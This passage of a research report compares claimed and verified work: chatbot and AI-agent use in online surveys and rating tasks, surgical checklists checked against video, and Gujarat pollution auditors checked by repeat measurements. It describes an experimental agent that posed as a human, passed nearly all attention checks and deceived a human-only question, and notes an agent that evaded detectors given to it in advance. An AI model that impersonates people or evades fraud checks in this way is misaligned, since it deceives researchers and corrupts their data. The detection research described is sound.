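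Their results on prevention are harder to interpret. An explicit request not to use AI reduced the number flagged on Prolific from four to none, which could easily be chance with groups of 50. On MTurk, disabling copy and paste seems to have reduced chatbot use, though it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Keystroke data was missing for another 13.7%, possibly because the participants had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

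Unlike the participants in the keystroke study, the people Xu and Malkin flagged did worse on a simple reading check, which 67.4% of them passed, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones without reading. But 41 of the 46 people flagged were on MTurk, so the low pass rate may be due more to MTurk than to chatbot use in general.

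### The dispute over AI agents

All these studies concern people who use a chatbot while they work. A separate argument concerns AI agents, programs that open a survey and complete it by themselves. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes an agent he built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The agent took on an invented person's age, income and education, kept track of its earlier answers, paused for as long as a person would take to read, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. In one question, humans were instructed to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

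Westwood had shown what an agent can do in a test, and he acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how much AI fraud was taking place. With Samuel Frederick, he later used typing speed and pasting to audit one platform and called the contamination real and substantial. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues objected that this confused asking a chatbot for help with an answer, which takes no special skill, with the very different case of an agent working unattended. On a platform such as Prolific, an agent needs an account with a credible history and has to avoid the platform's fraud detection over many surveys, which Westwood hadn't tested. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply. Andrew Gordon, one of the co-authors, works for Prolific, and another had advised the company.

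Gordon also led Prolific's own study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, published in April 2026. The team recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and found signs of agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less everywhere else. The suspicious responses were poor, whereas real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that most of the suspicious responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

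Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* sets out the objections. Prolific, which sells access to human participants, paid for the study. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, soon cited the results to customers in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026). He told them that a good response costs $8.26 on direct panels such as Prolific and $74.43 on marketplace platforms, and promised a double refund for any agent found in their data. Prolific's financial interest makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

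Outsiders can't check the detection tool because Prolific hasn't released it. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, raised this objection. According to Gordon, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero errors in 124 human surveys is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%, more than the 1% the study was trying to measure. The 125 AI surveys also came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built, so they are little evidence of whether the tool would catch an agent designed to evade it.

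The study also recruited only people with high approval ratings, which probably excluded some of the accounts most likely to cheat, though it is unclear how much this lowered the result. Xu and Malkin also required a high approval rate on MTurk, and it gave them no protection.

In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, none of them from Prolific, published a more open test, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection methods on 211 people who took the survey in person and on a range of AI agents, then kept the five methods that flagged many agents and very few humans. At least one of the five flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person and 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, which was not a statistically significant difference. The rate was 41.0% on MTurk and ranged from 8.6% to 19.6% on the other five platforms.

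This supports Prolific's claims about its own platform more than its claims about competitors, though people who pasted text may account for some of the failures. Agents like Westwood's failed the tests. The only agent that evaded them every time belonged to the one expert who had received the tests from the group in advance. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

That cost makes such an agent pointless for surveys, but not necessarily for rating work. The agent took 22.5 minutes. A reviewer on OpenAI's Project Lily, paid more than $50 an hour, would earn about $19 in that time. Anyone using an agent this way would still have to get past the vendor's interviews and find out which checks the vendor uses.

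### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Platform | Data collected | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk | June 2023 | Summaries in a chatbot's style | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific | July 2023 | Summaries in a chatbot's style, no request or hurdle | 28–35% |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific | May–July 2025 | Answers the participant had not typed | 9% |
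| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | July–August 2025 | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | July–August 2025 | Copying and pasting, or an admission | 83.7% |
| Prolific's study | Nine platforms other than MTurk | Published 2026 | Surveys completed by an agent | 1% or less |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Prolific | Published 2026 | Failure of any of five AI tests | 6.0% |

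The figure of 1% or less doesn't contradict the 9%. Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's answers is still a person using an ordinary browser, so a test for agents shouldn't flag them. Prolific's own study also found evidence of people using chatbots, especially for difficult or open-ended questions. The two sides disagree about unattended agents, but neither denies that participants get help from chatbots.

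Estimates of AI use depend on the method, even for the same people. In the prevention study's group with no request and no hurdle, the classifier put AI use at 27.6%, while 15.8% of participants admitted it and 10.9% left strong evidence. Looser measures give higher figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people also copy text to look up a word. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of Prolific participants reported using AI for open-ended questions. That survey asked about habits, and someone who occasionally uses a chatbot won't use one in every study.

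The platform also matters, as Xu and Malkin's comparison shows most clearly. But their 83.7% may not represent 41 separate people, since 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) examined two other MTurk studies and concluded that 33% to 56.4% of accounts probably belonged to people running several at once. A few such people could produce very high rates of chatbot use. Amazon has since stopped accepting new MTurk customers.

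The figures for Prolific, about a third in 2023 and 9% in 2025, can't show a trend in either direction. The 2023 task was almost ideal for a chatbot, the workers had no instructions about AI, and the researchers judged the style of the text instead of the keystrokes. A real drop would also be remarkable, because chatbots became far more popular in those two years.

Pay probably doesn't explain much of the variation in chatbot use, because the two summary studies and Xu and Malkin paid similar rates, £9 to £10 or about $15 an hour. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues paid roughly half as much, $1 for a survey that took people about eight minutes, but they were mainly looking for agents. These studies can't show whether better pay would reduce chatbot use, as "Alice" and other raters believe. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a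 registered experiment on the economic causes, with about 3,000 participants, and is due to run until the end of December 2026.

### When the answer is a single click

In a preference comparison, the rater chooses an answer without writing anything, so there is no writing style to analyse and no pasted text to detect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that AI detectors need text and don't suit tasks like this. Prolific tells its customers that its check for chatbot-written answers works only on free-text questions. Its check for agents works on any type of question, but here the rater is a person who reads a chatbot's verdict in one window and clicks in another.

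Some traces remain, but they are all weak. The rater may have to copy the two answers into the chatbot, but a conscientious rater also copies text to check facts. Frequent switching between windows is no better as a sign. Xu and Malkin used it to classify 79.9% of their participants correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for 76.9%.

Speed is also a doubtful guide to chatbot use, although OpenAI's reviewers treat very fast work as a sign of it. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Other researchers inferred from a finer analysis of response times that bots were in their Prolific data, but conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that those signs were insufficient.

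Chatbot use may well be rarer in comparisons than in writing tasks, because a chatbot saves a lot of effort on a 100-word summary and much less on a click. A rater who wants to save time can just pick the longer answer. The inconsistent questionnaires and failed reading checks suggest that some people who outsource their writing also click carelessly. For comparisons, ordinary superficial completion may be the bigger problem, and keystroke logs can't detect that either.

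Written justifications only partly reveal whether a rater let a chatbot choose. A rater who chose carefully may still have a chatbot write the justification, especially in a second language, and a rater who copied the chatbot's choice can type six words by hand. The remaining option is to look for patterns in the choices themselves, such as whether a rater agrees with other people in ways that a chatbot's answers wouldn't account for. A later section explains this approach, called peer prediction.

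## Surgical checklists recorded as done and checked on video

In a few operating theatres, cameras and microphones record the surgical team while a nurse fills in a safety checklist, so researchers can check whether the team did what the nurse ticked. Researchers in Copenhagen compared video and checklist for the same operations and found that nurses had ticked 89% of the items but the teams had completed only 47%. Researchers who study online workers usually have to infer from keystrokes and writing style whether someone did the work.

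### The checklist and its public score

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The original has 19 items in three stages:

- At *sign-in*, before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and consent, and ask about risks such as allergies.
- At *time-out*, before the first incision, they introduce themselves, confirm the patient and procedure again, and discuss what might go wrong.
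- At *sign-out*, before the patient leaves the room, they count instruments and sponges, check the labels on specimens, and go over concerns about recovery.

Surgical staff do many of the checks on the list anyway. With the checklist, they say each item aloud so that a colleague can object if something is wrong. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA) recommends going through the sign-in items with the patient where possible.

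Managers and governments can't attend every operation, so they rely on records to find out whether staff use the surgical checklist. In Ontario, Canada, the health ministry has required hospitals since July 2010 to publish the percentage of operations in which they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) explains that a coordinator, often a theatre nurse, typically decides whether the team completed the checklist. Each operation is therefore recorded as a single yes or no. One hospital's report, CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023), lists 4,849 completed checklists for 4,939 operations in the second half of 2019, or 98.17%. From 2013 to 2019 the hospital's rate never fell below 97%, and in 2016 it was 100%. Rates this high are of little use for telling careful teams from careless ones.

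### Forty-five operations in Copenhagen

For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) studied gynaecological operations at Rigshospitalet, a large Copenhagen hospital, between August and October 2021. The theatre had an OR Black Box, a system that records video, sound and the patient's vital signs. The team recorded 47 operations and excluded two, one because the sound failed and one because the patient withdrew consent.

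The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items and appeared only on a computer screen. The circulating nurse, who assists around the room, was responsible for ticking every item. Three researchers watched the recordings and counted an item as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. For the risks of airway trouble and aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs), a question about loose teeth or heartburn was enough. They then looked up the ticks for the same operation.

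| Stage | Stage performed: video | Stage performed: record | Items completed: video | Items completed: record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (15 items) | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out (8 items) | 100% | 100% | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out (5 items) | 80% | 93% | 57% | 92% |

The 57% covers only the 36 operations that had a sign-out. If the other nine count as zero, it falls to about 45%. The nurses recorded a sign-out in 42 operations, so at least six of those had no sign-out on video in the period when it should have happened.

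The researchers counted a stage as performed if the team held it at the right time, so a stage could score 100% even if the team skipped most of its items. Every time-out included the patient's identity and the procedure. A team that confirmed only those two things would have performed the stage but completed two of its eight items, or 25%, the lowest time-out score in the study. Half of the time-outs lasted no more than about 42 seconds.

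The results for single items varied much more than those for stages:

| Item | Said aloud at the right stage | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Known allergies | 37 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 5 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Team introductions | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Correct positioning of the patient | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
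| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 15 of 36 | 42 of 42 |

### What the missing items mean

The staff neglected fewer than half of their checks, because they did some of the uncredited ones silently or at another time. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to meet the researchers' rule. An early count is also less useful, since a sponge can go missing afterwards. They checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but almost never said so. When they discussed the patient's position, they generally did it before the anaesthetic instead of at the time-out. They also did some sign-in checks before the patient arrived.

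The scoring rule explains only part of the gap. Counting the sponge, machine, oximeter and positioning checks as done in every operation where the stage took place raises the video figure to about 60%, still far below the 89% in the record. Some of the remaining checks may also have been done silently, but colleagues have to speak to introduce themselves.

The nurses ticked five sign-in items, including blood loss, antibiotics and the machine check, in the same 31 operations and left all five blank in the other 14. On video, staff mentioned one of the five in 30 operations and another in only one. The nurses probably filled in these items as a block. Ticking "blood loss" when nobody has considered it is superficial completion, but a nurse who has just watched the anaesthetist test the machine may tick that box in good faith. Nothing in the study suggests that the nurses gained anything by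 ticking too much, unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them. The nurses also left the identity box empty in at least six operations where the team had confirmed the patient's identity aloud.

The 45 operations took place in one theatre, and nearly all of them were planned. The staff knew about the cameras, though the system had been there for almost a year. If being filmed made them more careful, the gap in other theatres may be larger.

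A second hospital had almost the same result. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian hospital. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but observers saw 46.8% on video, compared with 95% and 47% in Copenhagen. The match is this close partly by luck, since the hospitals used different lists, but it makes the Copenhagen gap harder to dismiss as the habit of one team. At the Belgian hospital, more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out at all.

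In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point out that in ordinary audits a team member reports compliance and may feel pressure to report it as good. The Belgian teams completed fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, though they communicated about equally well with both.

### Colorado, Switzerland and the size of the unit

Most hospitals have no such cameras. In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey had introduced the state's checklist. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), staff at ten hospitals observed 854 operations. The observers were usually familiar colleagues who weren't taking part in the operation, and the teams didn't know anyone was taking notes.

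The teams verified the correct patient and procedure in 95% to 99% of cases. They introduced themselves in 30%, discussed expected blood loss in 19% and discussed the length of the operation in 16%. Three hospitals completed the checks before anaesthesia in 5% of cases or fewer. Observers reported that physicians participated actively in only 71% of cases, and in 9% they wrote that most of the team wasn't paying attention.

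Biffl and colleagues partly defended the teams, arguing that people who work together every day don't need introductions and that expected blood loss may seem irrelevant in a routine hernia repair. But a team that decides each time which items matter is no longer using the list to check its own judgement.

Twelve Swiss hospitals reported on their own checklists for 8,622 operations in 2020 and 2021. The average compliance rate was 91% (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022, *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*), but a stage counted as "applied" if staff had completed at least one item. The rate for the time-out was 94%, and the median time-out list had 12 items. A team that completed each item with a probability of only 20%, independently of the others, would still complete at least one in 93% of its time-outs (1 − 0.8¹²).

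The Swiss teams almost certainly did better than that. Ten of the hospitals recorded when a stage was only partly complete, and excluding those partial stages gives a rate of 81%. The other two could report only "applied" or "not applied", so the 81% may still include some partial stages. Fridrich and colleagues had no outside check on any of these reports, and they warn that high compliance rates can create a false sense of safety.

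Switzerland's 91% and Colorado's 16% and 30% therefore don't show that Swiss surgeons are more careful. The Swiss figure is for stages and comes from the hospitals' own records, while the Colorado figures are for single items that an observer listened for. Any task with several steps has this problem if the record allows only one answer. For instance, when a user approves a coding agent's action, the log shows the same click whether the user read the whole command or only its first word.

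Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed operations at a children's hospital where staff had documented the pre-incision stage as complete 100% of the time. For most of the individual items, the teams had either skipped the step or not carried it out as intended. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Biffl and colleagues report that administrative audits in five British hospitals put checklist use at 95%, while observers of 294 operations found that teams shared all the required information in 55%.

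### Does the checklist save lives?

The checklist spread rapidly because of a study in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that after the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. But the study compared periods before and after the change, without a randomised control group, and five of the eight hospitals had no significant improvement.

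Ontario's reporting rule made a much larger comparison possible. Urbach and colleagues compared outcomes in 101 hospitals for the three months before and after the checklist's introduction, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. From mid-2010, the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

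The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This interval rules out anything like the halving in the 2009 study, but a fall of up to a fifth remains possible.

The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape replied in an accompanying editorial that the problem was probably how staff used the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) takes its title from this objection. Urbach and colleagues had accepted that poor adherence could explain the result, since Ontario required no formal team training.

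The Danish and Belgian recordings make Leape's reply more plausible. If nurses can tick 89% of the items when teams complete 47%, then teams could skip many items and still produce a yes-or-no report of 98%. But nobody filmed the Ontario operations, and the recordings can't show that patients would have fared better if the teams had said every item aloud.

In 2019 the BMJ published a debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, between David Urbach and Justin Dimick on one side and Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande on the other. Haynes and Gawande, who both worked on the 2009 study, argued that the checklist works when hospitals get help to introduce it. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a Scottish safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such fall among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in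 hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, but not in the others. Haynes and Gawande added that England had ordered hospitals to use the checklist without such support, and that hospitals there documented it at very high rates but actually used it inconsistently.

Urbach and Dimick answered that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from the rest in many ways that could save lives. Deaths didn't fall in South Carolina as a whole. Urbach and Dimick raised the same objection to a Dutch study in which patients with a fully completed checklist had less than half the odds of dying, although the hospital's overall death rate did not change significantly. Staff at that hospital completed the list less often in emergencies and for sicker patients. A team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely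 to die with or without it. Comparing complete with incomplete checklists would then make the list look effective even if it did nothing.

The only randomised trial published by 2019, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. According to Urbach and Dimick, critics objected that the trial wasn't blinded and that its analysis left out patients whose teams hadn't followed the checklist, which reintroduces the same bias.

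Better evidence would require researchers to assign support at random and measure actual use. They could give team training to half the hospitals in a study, film the checklist in all of them, and count deaths and complications among all patients, including those whose teams skipped items. If the trained teams completed many more items and their patients did better, that would strengthen Leape's explanation. If completion rose but outcomes stayed the same, poor use would no longer be a good explanation for Ontario's result. Training might also help patients in ways unrelated to the checklist, so a third group of hospitals would need the training without the checklist.

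To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 0.71% to 0.60%, such a trial would need about 84,000 operations in each group, and more once the analysis allows for differences between hospitals. A trial that counted complications could be smaller, because they are more common than deaths. The largest video study here, *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance*, covered 7,243 operations at seven North American centres. Surgical teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them and a closing debrief in 62.3%.

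### Why the gap was measurable

The Copenhagen team could measure the gap because the recorder worked independently of the nurse who filled in the checklist. A second form completed by the same nurse would probably have repeated the same errors. Independence alone isn't enough, though. Outlier's random screenshots of workers' desktops are also independent, but they can't show whether a rater read the two answers on the screen. The checklist was easier to verify because it requires people to speak.

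The hospital's fixed list of 28 items also helped. If the researchers had checked only whether the team held a time-out, they would have found a rate of 100% in both the video and the record.

The third advantage was that Møller and colleagues could match each video to the checklist from the same operation. Staff discussed the risk of aspiration in 30 of the 45 operations, and nurses ticked that item in 31. Separate surveys of the videos and checklists would have produced 67% and 69%, and the checklists would have looked accurate. But when the operations were compared one by one, video and checklist agreed on this item in only 58% of them. If the nurses had placed their 31 ticks at random, the expected agreement would have been 56%.

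## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the firms they audited

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so these auditors, unlike the Copenhagen nurses, gained from flattering records. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in which the researchers stopped about half the factories from choosing their auditors.

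### How a plant bought a passing report

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, describes the case. The state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them properly.

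Auditors visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time. They were supposed to sample the waste water and the gas from the boiler chimney, and they sent the results to both the plant and the Board. The scheme had rules against cheating. Each team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing its certificate over inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row.

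Audits were suspiciously cheap. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants under the existing scheme paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Few auditors could have taken all the samples and paid a laboratory at those prices. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report to 3ie, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

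A plant with a passing report avoided penalties, which ranged from a warning letter to having its electricity cut off, and saved the cost of cleaning up. The auditor saved the cost of sampling and was more likely to keep the client, who could otherwise hire someone more lenient. The Board trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them, which made cheating even safer. Industry representatives went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the Board wasn't following up on them.

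### Two readings from the same chimney

To check the auditors, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to make unannounced visits and measure the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. At plants under the existing scheme, the colleges made these visits only near the end of the second year. The auditors there hadn't been told that their readings might be checked, and the results affected neither their pay nor the Board's decisions.

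The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The percentages correspond to 74 plants under the existing scheme:

| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Over the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors reported that 5 of the 74 plants were over the limit, while the colleges found 44. The auditors placed 54 plants just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 there. The auditors' reports therefore had 39 too few plants above the limit and 40 too many just below it.

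Across the eight pollutants compared, about 16% of the auditors' readings exceeded the limit, compared with 44% of the colleges'. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the reformed scheme, so the plants weren't a random sample of Gujarat's factories.

Plants cutting their emissions just for the audit can't explain much of the difference between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their filters on the day and switch them off before the college arrived, which would give even an honest auditor a lower reading. But plants in the reformed scheme also knew their dates, and there the auditors and the colleges nearly agreed on how many readings were within the limit.

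### How a cluster reveals false reports

A single report of 140 milligrams is unremarkable, and nobody can prove it false later because the smoke has blown away. Many such reports together can still be very strong evidence of false reporting.

Suppose an audit team files 15 reports, the most it is allowed in a year, and 12 of them put particulates between 112.5 and 150 milligrams, or 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range, so 15 honest reports should include about three. If the team's plants are typical and their readings are independent, the chance of 12 or more falling in that range is less than one in a million. Roughly nine of the reports are probably false, but the regulator can't tell which ones.

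The calculation depends on knowing how many readings should fall in the range. Without the repeat measurements, a cluster below the limit could have an innocent explanation. Plants might clean their smoke just enough to comply, since cleaning costs money, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. Either would make the true readings cluster too. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations because the colleges' repeat readings did not cluster below the limit.

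Auditors could also report false numbers for plants that met the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some auditors reported readings just under the limit by default, because that was cheaper than sampling the gas and documenting a very low reading. An auditor who did this for a clean plant completed the report superficially but hid no excess pollution. That report would look the same as one that used the same number to protect a dirty plant.

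The method could work on raters' records wherever there is a threshold. If a platform rejected tasks finished in under four minutes, and a large share of the recorded times fell between 4:00 and 4:10, some raters would probably be waiting for the timer. As in Gujarat, the platform would need to know how long the work normally takes, and it still couldn't prove that any one rater who took 4 minutes and 6 seconds had waited.

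### New rules for half the plants

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed scheme and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
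- **Repeat measurements.** The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at a median of ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

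The researchers scored accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant, putting the differences on a common scale and averaging them. Readings that were too high could offset readings that were too low. This was appropriate because emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, whereas an auditor who favours clients will nearly always be too low.

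Under the old scheme, the auditors' readings were within the limit 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges' readings. Under the new scheme, the difference was 5.4 points, 81% smaller. The excess of readings just below the limit fell from 27 points to 8.5. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new scheme still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

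In both schemes, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to file. When the researchers reweighted the data so that the reporting plants resembled the whole sample, the reform's effect on false passes shrank from 23.4 to 19 points, which is still large.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants in the new scheme than at plants under the old rules, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. This is relevant to the dispute about whether careless ratings are caused by bad raters or bad working conditions. In Gujarat, at least, how truthfully the same firms reported depended on who chose them, paid them and checked their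 work.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed scheme. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and air pollution was 0.05 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One measure of organic waste in water averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at plants in the old scheme and 150 at plants in the new one. The limit was 30 for plants whose waste water received no further treatment.

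J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that worked on the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants combined. Part of this reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old scheme. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the average effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

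The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. This is because the Board's penalties gave moderately dirty plants little to fear from accurate reports. When inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of the Board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit.

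A parallel trial tested whether more frequent inspections would be enough. Retired Board staff helped raise inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger group of plants. According to preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues reported to 3ie, the Board cited these plants for more than twice as many violations but didn't impose significantly more of the costliest penalties. Pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to prove that extra inspections did less than better audits, but it gives regulators little reason to rely on inspections alone.

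### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the new scheme got all three from the start. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately and doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the money, and one who was checked but still depended on the plant for future work would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

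The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old scheme, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more. An average auditor who expected no checks would have earned more by continuing to invent readings.

The evidence on pay for accuracy is better, because the bonuses began a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution in the reformed scheme had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. It did not jump under the old scheme. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, and they also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, to explain the bonus formula. Some of the jump may have come from that feedback instead of the money.

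Checking may also have had an effect of its own. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges began visiting plants in the old scheme. Auditors whose clients had recently had a visit then reported more accurately at other plants in that scheme, presumably because they realised that checks were possible there too.

These gaps mattered when Gujarat adopted the reform. The Board's leaders approved it in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and introduced it only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. In 2019, however, the Board was still reading the reports itself instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". Gujarat had adopted a combination that the experiment never tested, and without repeat measurements it lacked the means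 to show whether that combination worked. The researchers estimated that repeating 20% of the readings would have cost about $180 per plant per year.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued its Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits assigned by a project's developer among an auditor's tasks, and it isn't obvious how that fits with random assignment. On 30 December 2025 the ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

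### China's automatic monitors

China's central government relied on local officials for air quality figures, and those officials had reasons to make their cities look clean. From about 2008 to 2012, cities reported their own number of "Blue Sky" days, and researchers later found the same pattern as in Gujarat, with readings clustered at the cutoff for a good day. Slides from ABFER (2026), an Asian network for research in finance and economics, summarise this history. The government then tackled the false reports by building a national network of automatic monitoring stations.

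In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations that switched to automatic monitoring. They had no second set of measurements, so they compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch. Turning on a new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so a sudden rise in reported pollution suggests that the earlier figures were too low. The cities switched on different days, so a single spell of bad weather is unlikely to explain the result.

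Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the estimated change was upward in more than 70% of the 123 cities and statistically significant in 33. A new instrument may give different readings from an old one even if nobody cheated, so a jump in one city doesn't prove that its officials did. Online searches for face masks and air filters also went up, which suggests that the public acted on the better information.

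In Gujarat, people still took the readings but had new reasons to report them honestly, while automatic monitoring in China removed much of officials' opportunity to alter the numbers, whatever their motives. Someone still has to buy the monitors, however, and the ABFER slides discuss newer research that links their procurement to under-reporting after the reform.

### Pollution readings and preferences

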